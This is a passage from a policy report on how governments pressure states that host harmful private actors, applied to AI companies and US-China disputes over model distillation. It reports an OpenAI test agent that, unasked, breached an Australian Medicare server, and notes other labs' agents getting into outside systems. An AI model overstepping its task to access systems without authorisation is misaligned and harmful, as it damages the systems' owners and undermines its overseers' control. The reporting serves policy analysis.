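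Pearlman and Atzili's clearest comparison is Egypt before and after 1956. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, and Israel retaliated against the Egyptian state. They say that both King Farouk's monarchy and the officers who overthrew it wanted to prevent the crossings, but neither had enough authority in the Gaza Strip to do so. After the Suez War Gamal Abdel Nasser's regime was much stronger and stopped attacks from Egyptian territory. In *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, Atzili describes a similar change in Syria, where Israeli retaliation achieved nothing in the 1960s but threats worked against the stable Assad regime in the 1970s.

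The Egyptian case does not isolate the effect of regime strength. Pearlman and Atzili point out that Nasser also learned from the war how badly he would lose another one. In the formula, *r*₁ fell while *q* and *P* rose, so we can't tell which change mattered more. The argument also risks being circular, because controlling armed groups is itself a sign of a strong regime. Judging strength by a regime's origins and institutions reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Pearlman and Atzili also claim only that strength is necessary, so a strong regime that likes having the group around may still refuse to restrain it.

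Pearlman and Atzili also ask why states go on punishing weak hosts. They attribute this to strategic culture, meaning that officials come to regard such punishment as right in itself and stop checking whether it works. During the 2006 war, a minister asked Dan Halutz, Israel's military chief, whether the government in Beirut could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly replied that this "is not my business". Hezbollah had killed about four Israelis a year in the six years before the war, and the war killed 165. At the earlier rate, Hezbollah would have taken about forty years to kill that many. Pearlman and Atzili accept that the rate might have changed, but they found no sign that anyone in the Israeli government had made the calculation.

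Lebanon's government changed its position in August 2025, when it told the army to draw up a plan to disarm Hezbollah. This followed a war in which Israel had killed the group's leader and many of its commanders. The attacks on Hezbollah probably did more to make this possible than the damage to Lebanon, since a host can more easily control a private actor that has lost much of its strength.

*Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) widens the comparison to hosts and patrons outside the Middle East. It explains outcomes by vulnerability, resilience and leverage, and contrasts Israel's failure to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah in the 1990s with two successes. Nazi Germany got Britain and France to coerce Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union got the United States to coerce Israel in 1973. In both successes, the state under pressure could withhold something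 the final target badly needed, such as military support. A government that controls an AI company's chips, electricity or contracts has similar leverage, but one that only hosts its registered office has very little.

A government that controls a private group can still secretly break a promise to restrain it. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz analysed this problem with a formal model in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (2010). For example, one state may demand that another stop arming rebels. Because both sides lose by fighting, there is usually some deal that both would prefer to war. But if the second state can secretly resume its support, the first has little reason to trust the deal, and they may end up fighting anyway. Schultz found that support for rebels was associated with a substantially higher risk of military disputes between states, and that these disputes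 were deadlier and more often repeated. He concludes that agreements to limit such support are unlikely to reduce violence unless they include monitoring or concessions by the state that wants the support to end.

This applies closely to internal use of AI models, which a host could promise to halt and then allow to continue. Concessions help because they give the host something to lose if it is caught cheating. However, Schultz studied governments that actively support rebels, whereas a government that hosts an AI company may simply be leaving it alone.

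A host may also value a dangerous private actor because other states fear it. Qiu (2022), in *State Support for Rebels and Interstate Bargaining*, observes that leaders have often backed foreign rebels to put pressure on a rival, and that they frequently choose weak groups. If a host uses a private actor for leverage in this way, loud complaints about the actor may lead the host to demand more in return for restraining it.

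### Ransomware gangs in Russia

The research on Israel concerns military force. In four disputes, the United States used other kinds of pressure, which are closer to what a government might do about an AI company.

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 an attack halted a pipeline that supplies roughly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and its owner, Colonial Pipeline, paid about $4.4 million. President Biden warned Vladimir Putin about such attacks in Geneva in June. In early July REvil, a gang that researchers believed to be in Russia, attacked the software company Kaseya. CyberScoop reported estimates that the damage spread to between 1,500 and 2,000 companies.

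Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July 2021. According to *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals* (Miller and Tucker, 2021), Biden said he expected Russia to act against an attack from its soil "even though it's not sponsored by the state", if the United States supplied enough information. Asked whether there would be consequences, he answered "Yes" but did not say what they would be. The Kremlin said that American agencies had made no requests in the past month, but a senior White House official told reporters that the agencies had made several specific ones.

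REvil went offline within days, according to Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022), though the timing doesn't prove that Moscow was responsible, and the gang reappeared in September. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, searched 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members and seized more than 426 million roubles, saying it was responding to an American request. DW reported that, according to an American official, one of those arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack. But Russia then had 100,000 troops on Ukraine's border, and Krebs on Security (2022) noted that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce tensions over the troops.

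Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. Moscow says Washington broke off the talks, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. The prosecutors' case also shrank. They blamed the United States for failing to cooperate and did not charge the suspects over attacks on Americans, according to SC Media's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles*. CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports* says their evidence covered only the stolen card details of two Mexicans living in the United States. Four of the men received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that a court sentenced four others to five years for card fraud in June 2025 and freed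 them at once because they had already served the time awaiting trial.

The raids showed that Russia could act against a gang whenever it chose, but it lacked a lasting reason to do so. After the invasion, the United States was punishing Russia heavily for the war, and arresting hackers would not have brought any relief. Russia was about as likely to be punished whether or not it arrested them, so the left-hand side of the formula was close to zero.

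Russia has acted against some criminals since then. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized servers and cryptocurrency from Cryptex, an exchange that laundered ransom payments, and from related services. About a week later Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* contrasts these arrests with the treatment of the gangs Conti and Trickbot, whose alleged leaders are on the EU's most-wanted list but have faced no visible Russian action. It argues that Moscow gives up criminals of little use to it and protects those who help its intelligence services. Recorded Future sells security intelligence, relies partly on leaked chats, and treats arrests as indicators of Russian priorities rather than proof. Still, its explanation fits the REvil case well.

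### Chinese chemicals and American tariffs

Mexican gangs make most of the fentanyl sold in the United States, largely from precursor chemicals that Chinese companies supply. Many of these chemicals have lawful uses. In 2019 China put all fentanyl-type drugs under control after Trump raised the matter with Xi Jinping, and Chinese exporters shifted to selling the precursors.

In February 2025 Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods over fentanyl, and in March he doubled it. China retaliated with tariffs on American coal, gas and farm products. In a white paper, it defended its record and told the United States to deal with its own drug problem. It also placed controls on two more fentanyl precursors in July. In October Trump and Xi reached a deal in South Korea. Trump halved the fentanyl tariff, and in November China began to require licences to export 13 chemicals to North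 America.

The tariffs rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Two lower courts ruled against them in 2025, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling ended the punishment without any action by China, and China then had less reason to enforce its side of the bargain. A government considering a threat against a host state over AI should first make sure that its own courts will let it carry out the threat.

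The controls were a real concession, but their effect on the drug trade is hard to measure. American overdose deaths had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, before the tariffs, so a later fall would not show that the controls had worked. Manufacturers can also change recipes, as they did after 2019.

### NSO Group and ASML

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, software that can take over a target's phone. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. The State Department said it was taking no action against the countries where the listed companies were based. But Israel's defence ministry licenses every sale of such software abroad, so the listing was also a criticism of the ministry's decisions.

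Foreign Minister Yair Lapid said NSO was a private company and its blacklisting had nothing to do with government policy. Within weeks, however, the defence ministry had reportedly cut the number of countries that Israeli firms could sell cyber tools to from 102 to 37, and it demanded stricter promises from buyers about how they would use the tools. Israeli officials also lobbied for NSO's removal from the blacklist. Israel had reportedly used Pegasus sales to improve relations with other governments, which helps explain why it limited the trade rather than ending it.

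ASML, the most valuable company in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one to a Chinese customer. American officials pressed the government to stop the sale, and it did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019. In September 2023 the government began requiring licences for some of ASML's older types of machine too, and it extended that requirement a year later. The United States did not punish the Netherlands, but it could apply its own export rules to machines containing American parts, and it had already done so for some models before the 2024 extension. China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

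| Host and private actor | Pressure | Value to the host | Host's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, ransomware gangs | Presidential warnings, later foreign police operations | Low for most gangs, high for those that help intelligence services | Strong | A few arrests, mostly for lesser offences; protection for the useful |
| China, chemical exporters | Tariffs on all Chinese goods | Low | Strong over large firms, weaker over many small ones | Retaliation, then some controls in return for lower tariffs |
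| Israel, NSO Group | Blacklisting the company | Considerable, for diplomacy and intelligence | Strong, through export licences | Fewer permitted buyers; the trade continued |
| Netherlands, ASML | Diplomacy, backed by American export rules | Very high | Strong | Compliance in steps |

The Netherlands had the most valuable company of the host countries and complied most fully, which the narrowness of the demand helps explain. The Dutch had to give up certain sales to one country, while ASML could keep developing its machines and selling them elsewhere. Compliance was also easy to check, since it is hard to hide the sale of a bus-sized machine that needs the maker's engineers to keep it running. The Netherlands is an American ally with its own worries about China, so it might have imposed some of the controls without pressure. The case is therefore a weak test of punishment, but good evidence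 that a government will limit even its most prized company if the demand is narrow enough.

### How hosts respond

Host governments often respond in several ways at once. Within a few months in 2025, China denied responsibility, retaliated and partly complied. A government that applies pressure should expect a mixed response and judge each part by how it affects the private actor.

Full compliance is rare, and it may last only as long as the conditions that produced it. Partial compliance is harder to judge. Israel's shorter list of buyers probably prevented some abuse, while Russia's card-fraud trials did little for the victims of ransomware. One way to judge partial compliance is to ask whether the host has changed what the private actor can do in the future or only punished past conduct.

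Denial is easiest when the demand is private or vague. Because the White House had not published any requests, the Kremlin could claim it had received none. In AI cases, the accusing government can make denial harder by sending dated evidence through a channel both sides acknowledge and naming the system and the step it wants the host to take.

A government can sometimes fairly blame the firm, as Lapid did, but the excuse is weak if officials approved the conduct in advance, as the Israeli ministry approved NSO's exports. Licensing AI developers would make it harder for a state to blame them, which gives governments a bad reason to avoid licensing.

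Retaliation can make the threatening state give way first. In April 2025 American tariffs on China, imposed over fentanyl and trade, reached a combined 145 per cent. China raised its own tariffs to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earth metals, which American manufacturers need, and in May both sides cut their tariffs sharply. A host that can retaliate like this lowers *q*, because carrying out the threat would harm the state that made it.

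A host may also take control of the company itself. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The United States had just extended its export restrictions to firms owned by blacklisted companies, and court papers showed that American officials had earlier told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to avoid the restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of chips, and the minister suspended his order in November.

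For AI, the most dangerous way for foreign pressure to succeed might be for the host government to seize the laboratory. The government could then stop the project, but it could also continue it in secret for military use. If it did continue, the company's conduct would at least be easier to attribute to the state.

### Companies that a host sees as vital

These cases apply only partly to the United States and China. Both governments can control their companies well enough to pass Pearlman and Atzili's test, despite the gaps in American law. But they would give up more than Russia would by restraining private actors. No Russian official thinks the country's future depends on REvil, whereas many American and Chinese officials think their country's future depends on its AI companies.

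Suppose, for illustration, that *r*₀ is still 0.9 and *r*₁ is still 0.3, and that the host would lose 60 by giving up a leading project. If *q* is 0.5, the punishment has to exceed 200. If the host's ability to retaliate cuts *q* to 0.2, it has to exceed 500, and few governments could impose that on a great power without starting a war. The host might lose only 10 by meeting a smaller demand, such as human supervision of one kind of experiment. Even with *q* at 0.2, a punishment of 84 would then be enough. The ASML case fits this pattern, and it suggests that foreign governments would do better to ask for limits on particular practices than for the end of a project.

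Narrow limits on training or internal use would be much harder to check than exports of machines. Schultz's conclusion applies here, so a credible demand would have to include some inspection. A government that considers its AI projects vital will resist foreign inspection, but it might accept inspectors from a body that it helps to run.

Disputes over other issues could also disrupt cooperation on AI. In 2021 the United States and Russia set up a regular channel for warning each other about dangers such as ransomware. According to Tufts University's *Mutual Warning*, it lasted from the preparations for the Geneva meeting until the invasion of Ukraine. Russia said in December 2025 that this cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). In August 2022 China suspended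 talks with the United States on drugs because Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. A channel for AI incidents could close just as abruptly, perhaps during a crisis when it would be most useful.

The United States applied the pressure in all four disputes, so they are little guide to how it would behave as the host. Mexico's complaint about American guns is a closer guide. For years Mexico has asked the United States to stop American dealers' weapons from reaching Mexican drug gangs. In February 2025, Trump promised to work on the problem in a deal that postponed American tariffs on Mexican goods. But Congress has protected gun makers from most lawsuits since 2005, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's case against several of them. The harm to Mexico was serious and the United States could plainly have done more, but Mexico could not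 threaten anything that would outweigh the gun industry's political support. Most countries worried about an American AI company would be in much the same position.

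## How have governments reacted when blamed for their AI companies?

Australia took its complaint about the Medicare intrusion to OpenAI. China and the United States, by contrast, argued for much of 2026 about what Chinese companies were doing with American models. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent found a way to make the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of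 the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. He was concerned that the agent had breached the portal without being asked to.

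The delay in reporting the intrusion annoyed the Australian government at least as much as the intrusion itself. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, the company emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff did not notice the email until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

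While in New York for the UN General Assembly, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express "extreme concern", then made the breach public. He also ordered an inquiry into why Australia's own agencies had missed it. The detailed news agency reports carried by WSVN and the Cyprus Mail mention no claim against the United States and no comment on the breach from Washington. The two governments may have discussed it privately.

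A formal claim would have been weak, because no evidence suggests that American officials directed the agent, and they could hardly have warned Australia about an intrusion that OpenAI took almost two months to find.

Australia also had practical reasons to deal with OpenAI directly. Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, and a diplomatic complaint might have become part of that dispute. OpenAI was also willing to make amends, and by 29 September it had apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

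Criminal law was less useful to the government than ministers first suggested. Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the government's taskforce was to consider referring it to the police. But the Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, goes further than the police and says the agent broke no current law. A prosecution would probably be difficult because Australia's main computer crime offence requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known until weeks later.

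On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. Australia plans mandatory safety standards, a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting duty, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

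The review also recommended a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company could commit it by developing a model that does harm without taking reasonable steps to prevent that harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. The offence is close to the due diligence standard in international law, except that the company would owe the duty and Australia would enforce it. Australia would not have to prove what American officials knew.

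OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the June intrusion. Albanese called the breach minor but "completely unacceptable", and Marles said Australia must engage with frontier companies if it wants to shape the technology. Some in the industry see Australia as a possible site for training frontier models, which gives the government another reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI's home state over the intrusion.

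Agents from other companies also got into outside systems during 2026. The Cyprus Mail notes that Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed such incidents, and ITPro reports that OpenAI had revealed six other cases of misbehaving agents a week before the Medicare announcement. Neither article mentions a government raising one of these cases with the developer's home state, though neither is about diplomacy. In the best-known case, the July attack on Hugging Face, no foreign government had an obvious reason to complain, because Hugging Face is based in New York and OpenAI is also a US company.

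### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them, and assembling 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* cites the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it lets a developer with few chips repeatedly reuse answers that took a lot of computing power to produce.

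Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, which bind their customers and not foreign governments.

American complaints began in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. Other governments were more worried at the time about how DeepSeek handled personal data. Italy's data protection authority moved to block its app, and Australia banned it from government devices. China's foreign ministry replied that the government would never require companies to collect or store data illegally. The ministry thus denied the state's involvement and left DeepSeek to defend its own practices.

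In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the claims baseless and a smear against China's achievements, according to Anews. He told the United States to stop suppressing Chinese technology.

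The United States was slower to impose penalties than to make accusations. By June a panel of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the export blacklist it had used against NSO Group. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

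In July American officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, warning that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an unnamed American official cited by The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no specific commitments. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that where distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

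Beijing's public answer was harsher than the one in Chengdu. On 27 July the commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemony" and said China would take all necessary measures to protect its interests, according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to open Chinese ones.

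In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about "aggressive, malicious" distillation by Chinese developers. It named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the advisory but hoped the United States would stop making unfounded accusations, the Global Times reported. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*.

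In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. To hold China to that promise over distillation, the United States would still have to show that distillation counts as theft and that the Chinese government knowingly supported it. American law generally gives no copyright in text written entirely by a machine, so the best argument for theft would rest on developers' efforts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which its owner keeps secret.

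There is little evidence that the Chinese state supported the alleged theft. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a policy package that encourages distillation, a lawful technique, as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but The Straits Times found no document instructing companies to distil American models.

The threats' effect on Chinese companies is unclear. Developers asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins. They may have feared American sanctions or embarrassing their own government. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that by mid-October the United States had blacklisted no company over distillation.

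American developers adopted technical defences. Anthropic, for instance, stopped customers from editing a conversation's history, because they could use such edits to draw out the model's reasoning. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected such defences to slow Chinese developers' interim releases, and limits on computing power to do more damage to the next generation of models.

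In November Washington targeted Chinese developers' computing power with its rule on rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected to need at least twelve months between major releases, instead of six, if it lost all its computing abroad. On 23 November the Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. It cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips, and did not cite distillation. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that Alibaba denied the subsidiary had ever diverted any and said it would pursue all legal avenues.

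### Beijing and the calls for curbs

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow worldwide. He said this would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

China's foreign ministry answered two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Neither rejected the idea that AI is dangerous. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for the faster creation of a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

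Amodei's essay was one company's opinion, and Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the day after it appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But the essay asked China for restraint without offering to lift the chip controls in return, and Beijing had little reason to accept both the restraint and the controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept limiting China's access to computing power.

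### The incident channel

Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but each government published its own wording. The White House used "SI" (for "super intelligence"), the term Trump prefers to "AI", while the Chinese State Council used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments may have meant the same thing, but they did not issue an agreed definition.

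The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of a channel between the two governments. If the definition covers stolen models, Washington could use the channel to complain about distillation, and Beijing might start to treat every message as another accusation. Limiting the definition to systems that are out of control or attacking something would make the channel easier to keep separate from the trade dispute.

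The channel would be most useful for telling an accident from an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in November that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A government might prevent retaliation by quickly telling the other that the agent belonged to a company and giving enough technical detail to check this. It would not be admitting responsibility, since it would be saying that the conduct was not its own.

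A government that had been warned about a company on its territory could no longer claim that it did not know, so governments may be more willing to send such warnings than to receive them.

By 10 November the two countries were still setting up the channel. Bessent said they "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) does not report whether the channel was working. The chip rule took effect the same day. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle their dispute over the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip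 row*.

### Do governments treat these as matters between states?

The table sorts these reactions by the usual ways in which a host or home government responds to pressure.

| Complaint | Addressed to | Government's reaction | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare intrusion, September 2026 | OpenAI | No recorded comment from Washington | None, since nobody publicly asked for one |
| DeepSeek's handling of data, early 2025 | The company | China denied requiring illegal data collection | Denial of state involvement |
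| White House memo, April 2026 | China and Chinese entities | China called it a smear | Denial |
| Chengdu meetings, July 2026 | Chinese regulators | Defended distillation, said it was open to acting on theft | Denial, with a hint of partial compliance |
| Sanctions threat, July 2026 | Chinese firms | China warned of "all necessary measures" | Denial and a threat to retaliate |
| Agencies' advisory, September 2026 | Six Chinese firms | China called the claims groundless | Denial |
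| Amodei's call for curbs, September 2026 | The American government | China condemned "fearmongering" | Rejection of the demand |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Data centres and their host states | China threatened countermeasures; Malaysia promised to comply | Threat to retaliate; compliance |

China's denials over distillation differ from Russia's over ransomware. The Kremlin said it had received no requests, whereas Chinese officials mostly argued that distillation was normal. They defended the industry as a national achievement and did not claim, as Israel's foreign minister did about NSO Group, that a private company's conduct has nothing to do with the government. Legally, such a defence is approval, which falls well short of adopting the companies' conduct as the state's own.

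The United States treated distillation as a matter between states, since its officials raised it with Chinese regulators. Its treasury secretary also threatened sanctions, but against the firms. In their statements, American officials alleged theft and malicious activity, but they did not ask China for compensation or accuse it of breaching a particular international obligation. In legal terms, this was political blame combined with threats of retorsion.

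Only the American complaint went from government to government, although it concerned a customer's breach of a company's terms of service. The Australian dispute concerned an agent's unauthorised entry into a government server, which is closer to the harm that the law of due diligence is meant to prevent, so legal seriousness does not explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that the United States and China are rivals who see each other's AI companies as instruments of national power, while Australia is an American ally that could get an apology from OpenAI within days. Two disputes are too few to prove this, and Australia might have acted differently if the agent had taken patients' records or shut down a hospital.

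China's replies are also weak evidence of how a blamed government behaves when it agrees that its company did wrong, because Beijing never accepted that distillation was wrong. The Medicare breach would have been a better test, as OpenAI admitted that its models "took actions we did not intend". But Australia does not appear to have made a formal complaint, so it is still unknown how Washington would answer one in such a case.

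## Is it better to target companies and executives than their governments?

Australia got an apology and a promise of help by calling OpenAI, but that works only with a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government calling it. Other companies may respond only to blacklists, financial sanctions, fines, market bans, lawsuits, criminal charges or arrests. A government can usually take these measures without proving that the host state broke international law, though several such measures have drawn the host government into the dispute.

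### Export blacklists

The US Commerce Department added NSO Group to the Entity List, its export blacklist, in 2021. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies to add, according to the Miami Herald's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. Licences to supply a listed company are hard to get because officials presume they will refuse them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. A company gets no hearing before it is listed, but it can apply for removal later.

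In January 2025 the department listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. In March it added 80 more entities from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) presented these additions as a way to hold back Chinese AI. They included subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur but not DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Zhipu kept releasing models, and in January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong and announced an image generator that it said was trained entirely on Huawei chips.

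Listed companies can also change their names to avoid detection. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, describe a trading company that the US Commerce Department listed in 2019 for seeking electronics for Iranian weapons. After the company changed its name, the department had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024. An AI developer with well-known researchers would be harder to hide this way than the shell companies that buy its chips.

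Washington also stops using the Entity List when it wants better relations with Beijing. The Commerce Department added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. In September 2025 it had extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities, adding an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated, and Washington suspended the extension for a year after Trump and Xi met in October. The restrictions on individual companies had become so broad that both governments treated them as part of their trade war.

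Another American list had a similar result. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as companies that support the Chinese military. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not contract directly with listed companies and, from 30 June 2027, may not buy anything they produce. Two weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American entities, including two rare earth companies. Its commerce ministry said it was responding to the list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

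Companies can often challenge weak evidence in the courts of the government targeting them, an option that a host state under diplomatic pressure rarely has. For example, after Alibaba sued, an American judge blocked some of the Pentagon's restrictions in late October, Global Times reported.

### Financial sanctions

Financial sanctions cut a company off from investors and banks. The US Treasury keeps a list of Chinese companies whose publicly traded securities Americans generally may not buy or sell (Morrison Foerster, 2026). In December 2021 it added SenseTime, a facial-recognition company that was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and completed it later that month. Chinese state-backed funds were among the main buyers.

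The Treasury can also freeze a person's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with that person. In March 2024 it did this to Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, a group of companies that sold phone spyware. Foreign banks often refuse to serve such people too, because the banks need access to dollars. This sanction would hurt an AI executive with foreign investments more than one whose wealth and customers are all in China.

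### Fines and market bans

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. The maximum fine under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may fine a provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, denies access for testing or ignores a request for changes. It must first hear the company, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

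Losing the European market through a withdrawal request under the European Commission's *Article 93* would usually cost a company more than the fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million, but if a fifth of its sales were in Europe, a ban would cost it €4 billion a year in revenue. A company might accept the fine to stay ahead of its rivals, but few could accept losing the European market.

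The Commission began by sending formal requests for information in late August, asking some providers about safety and security and more than 30 about training data and copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission later confirmed it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their software attacked other companies during tests.

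These questions have exposed a legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers say it does not. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this reading will lead to litigation. If the courts accept the official's reading, a developer could face a European fine for careless internal use, though only after something had gone wrong. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), thinks the Act is "not enough to regulate frontier AI models", particularly on cybersecurity.

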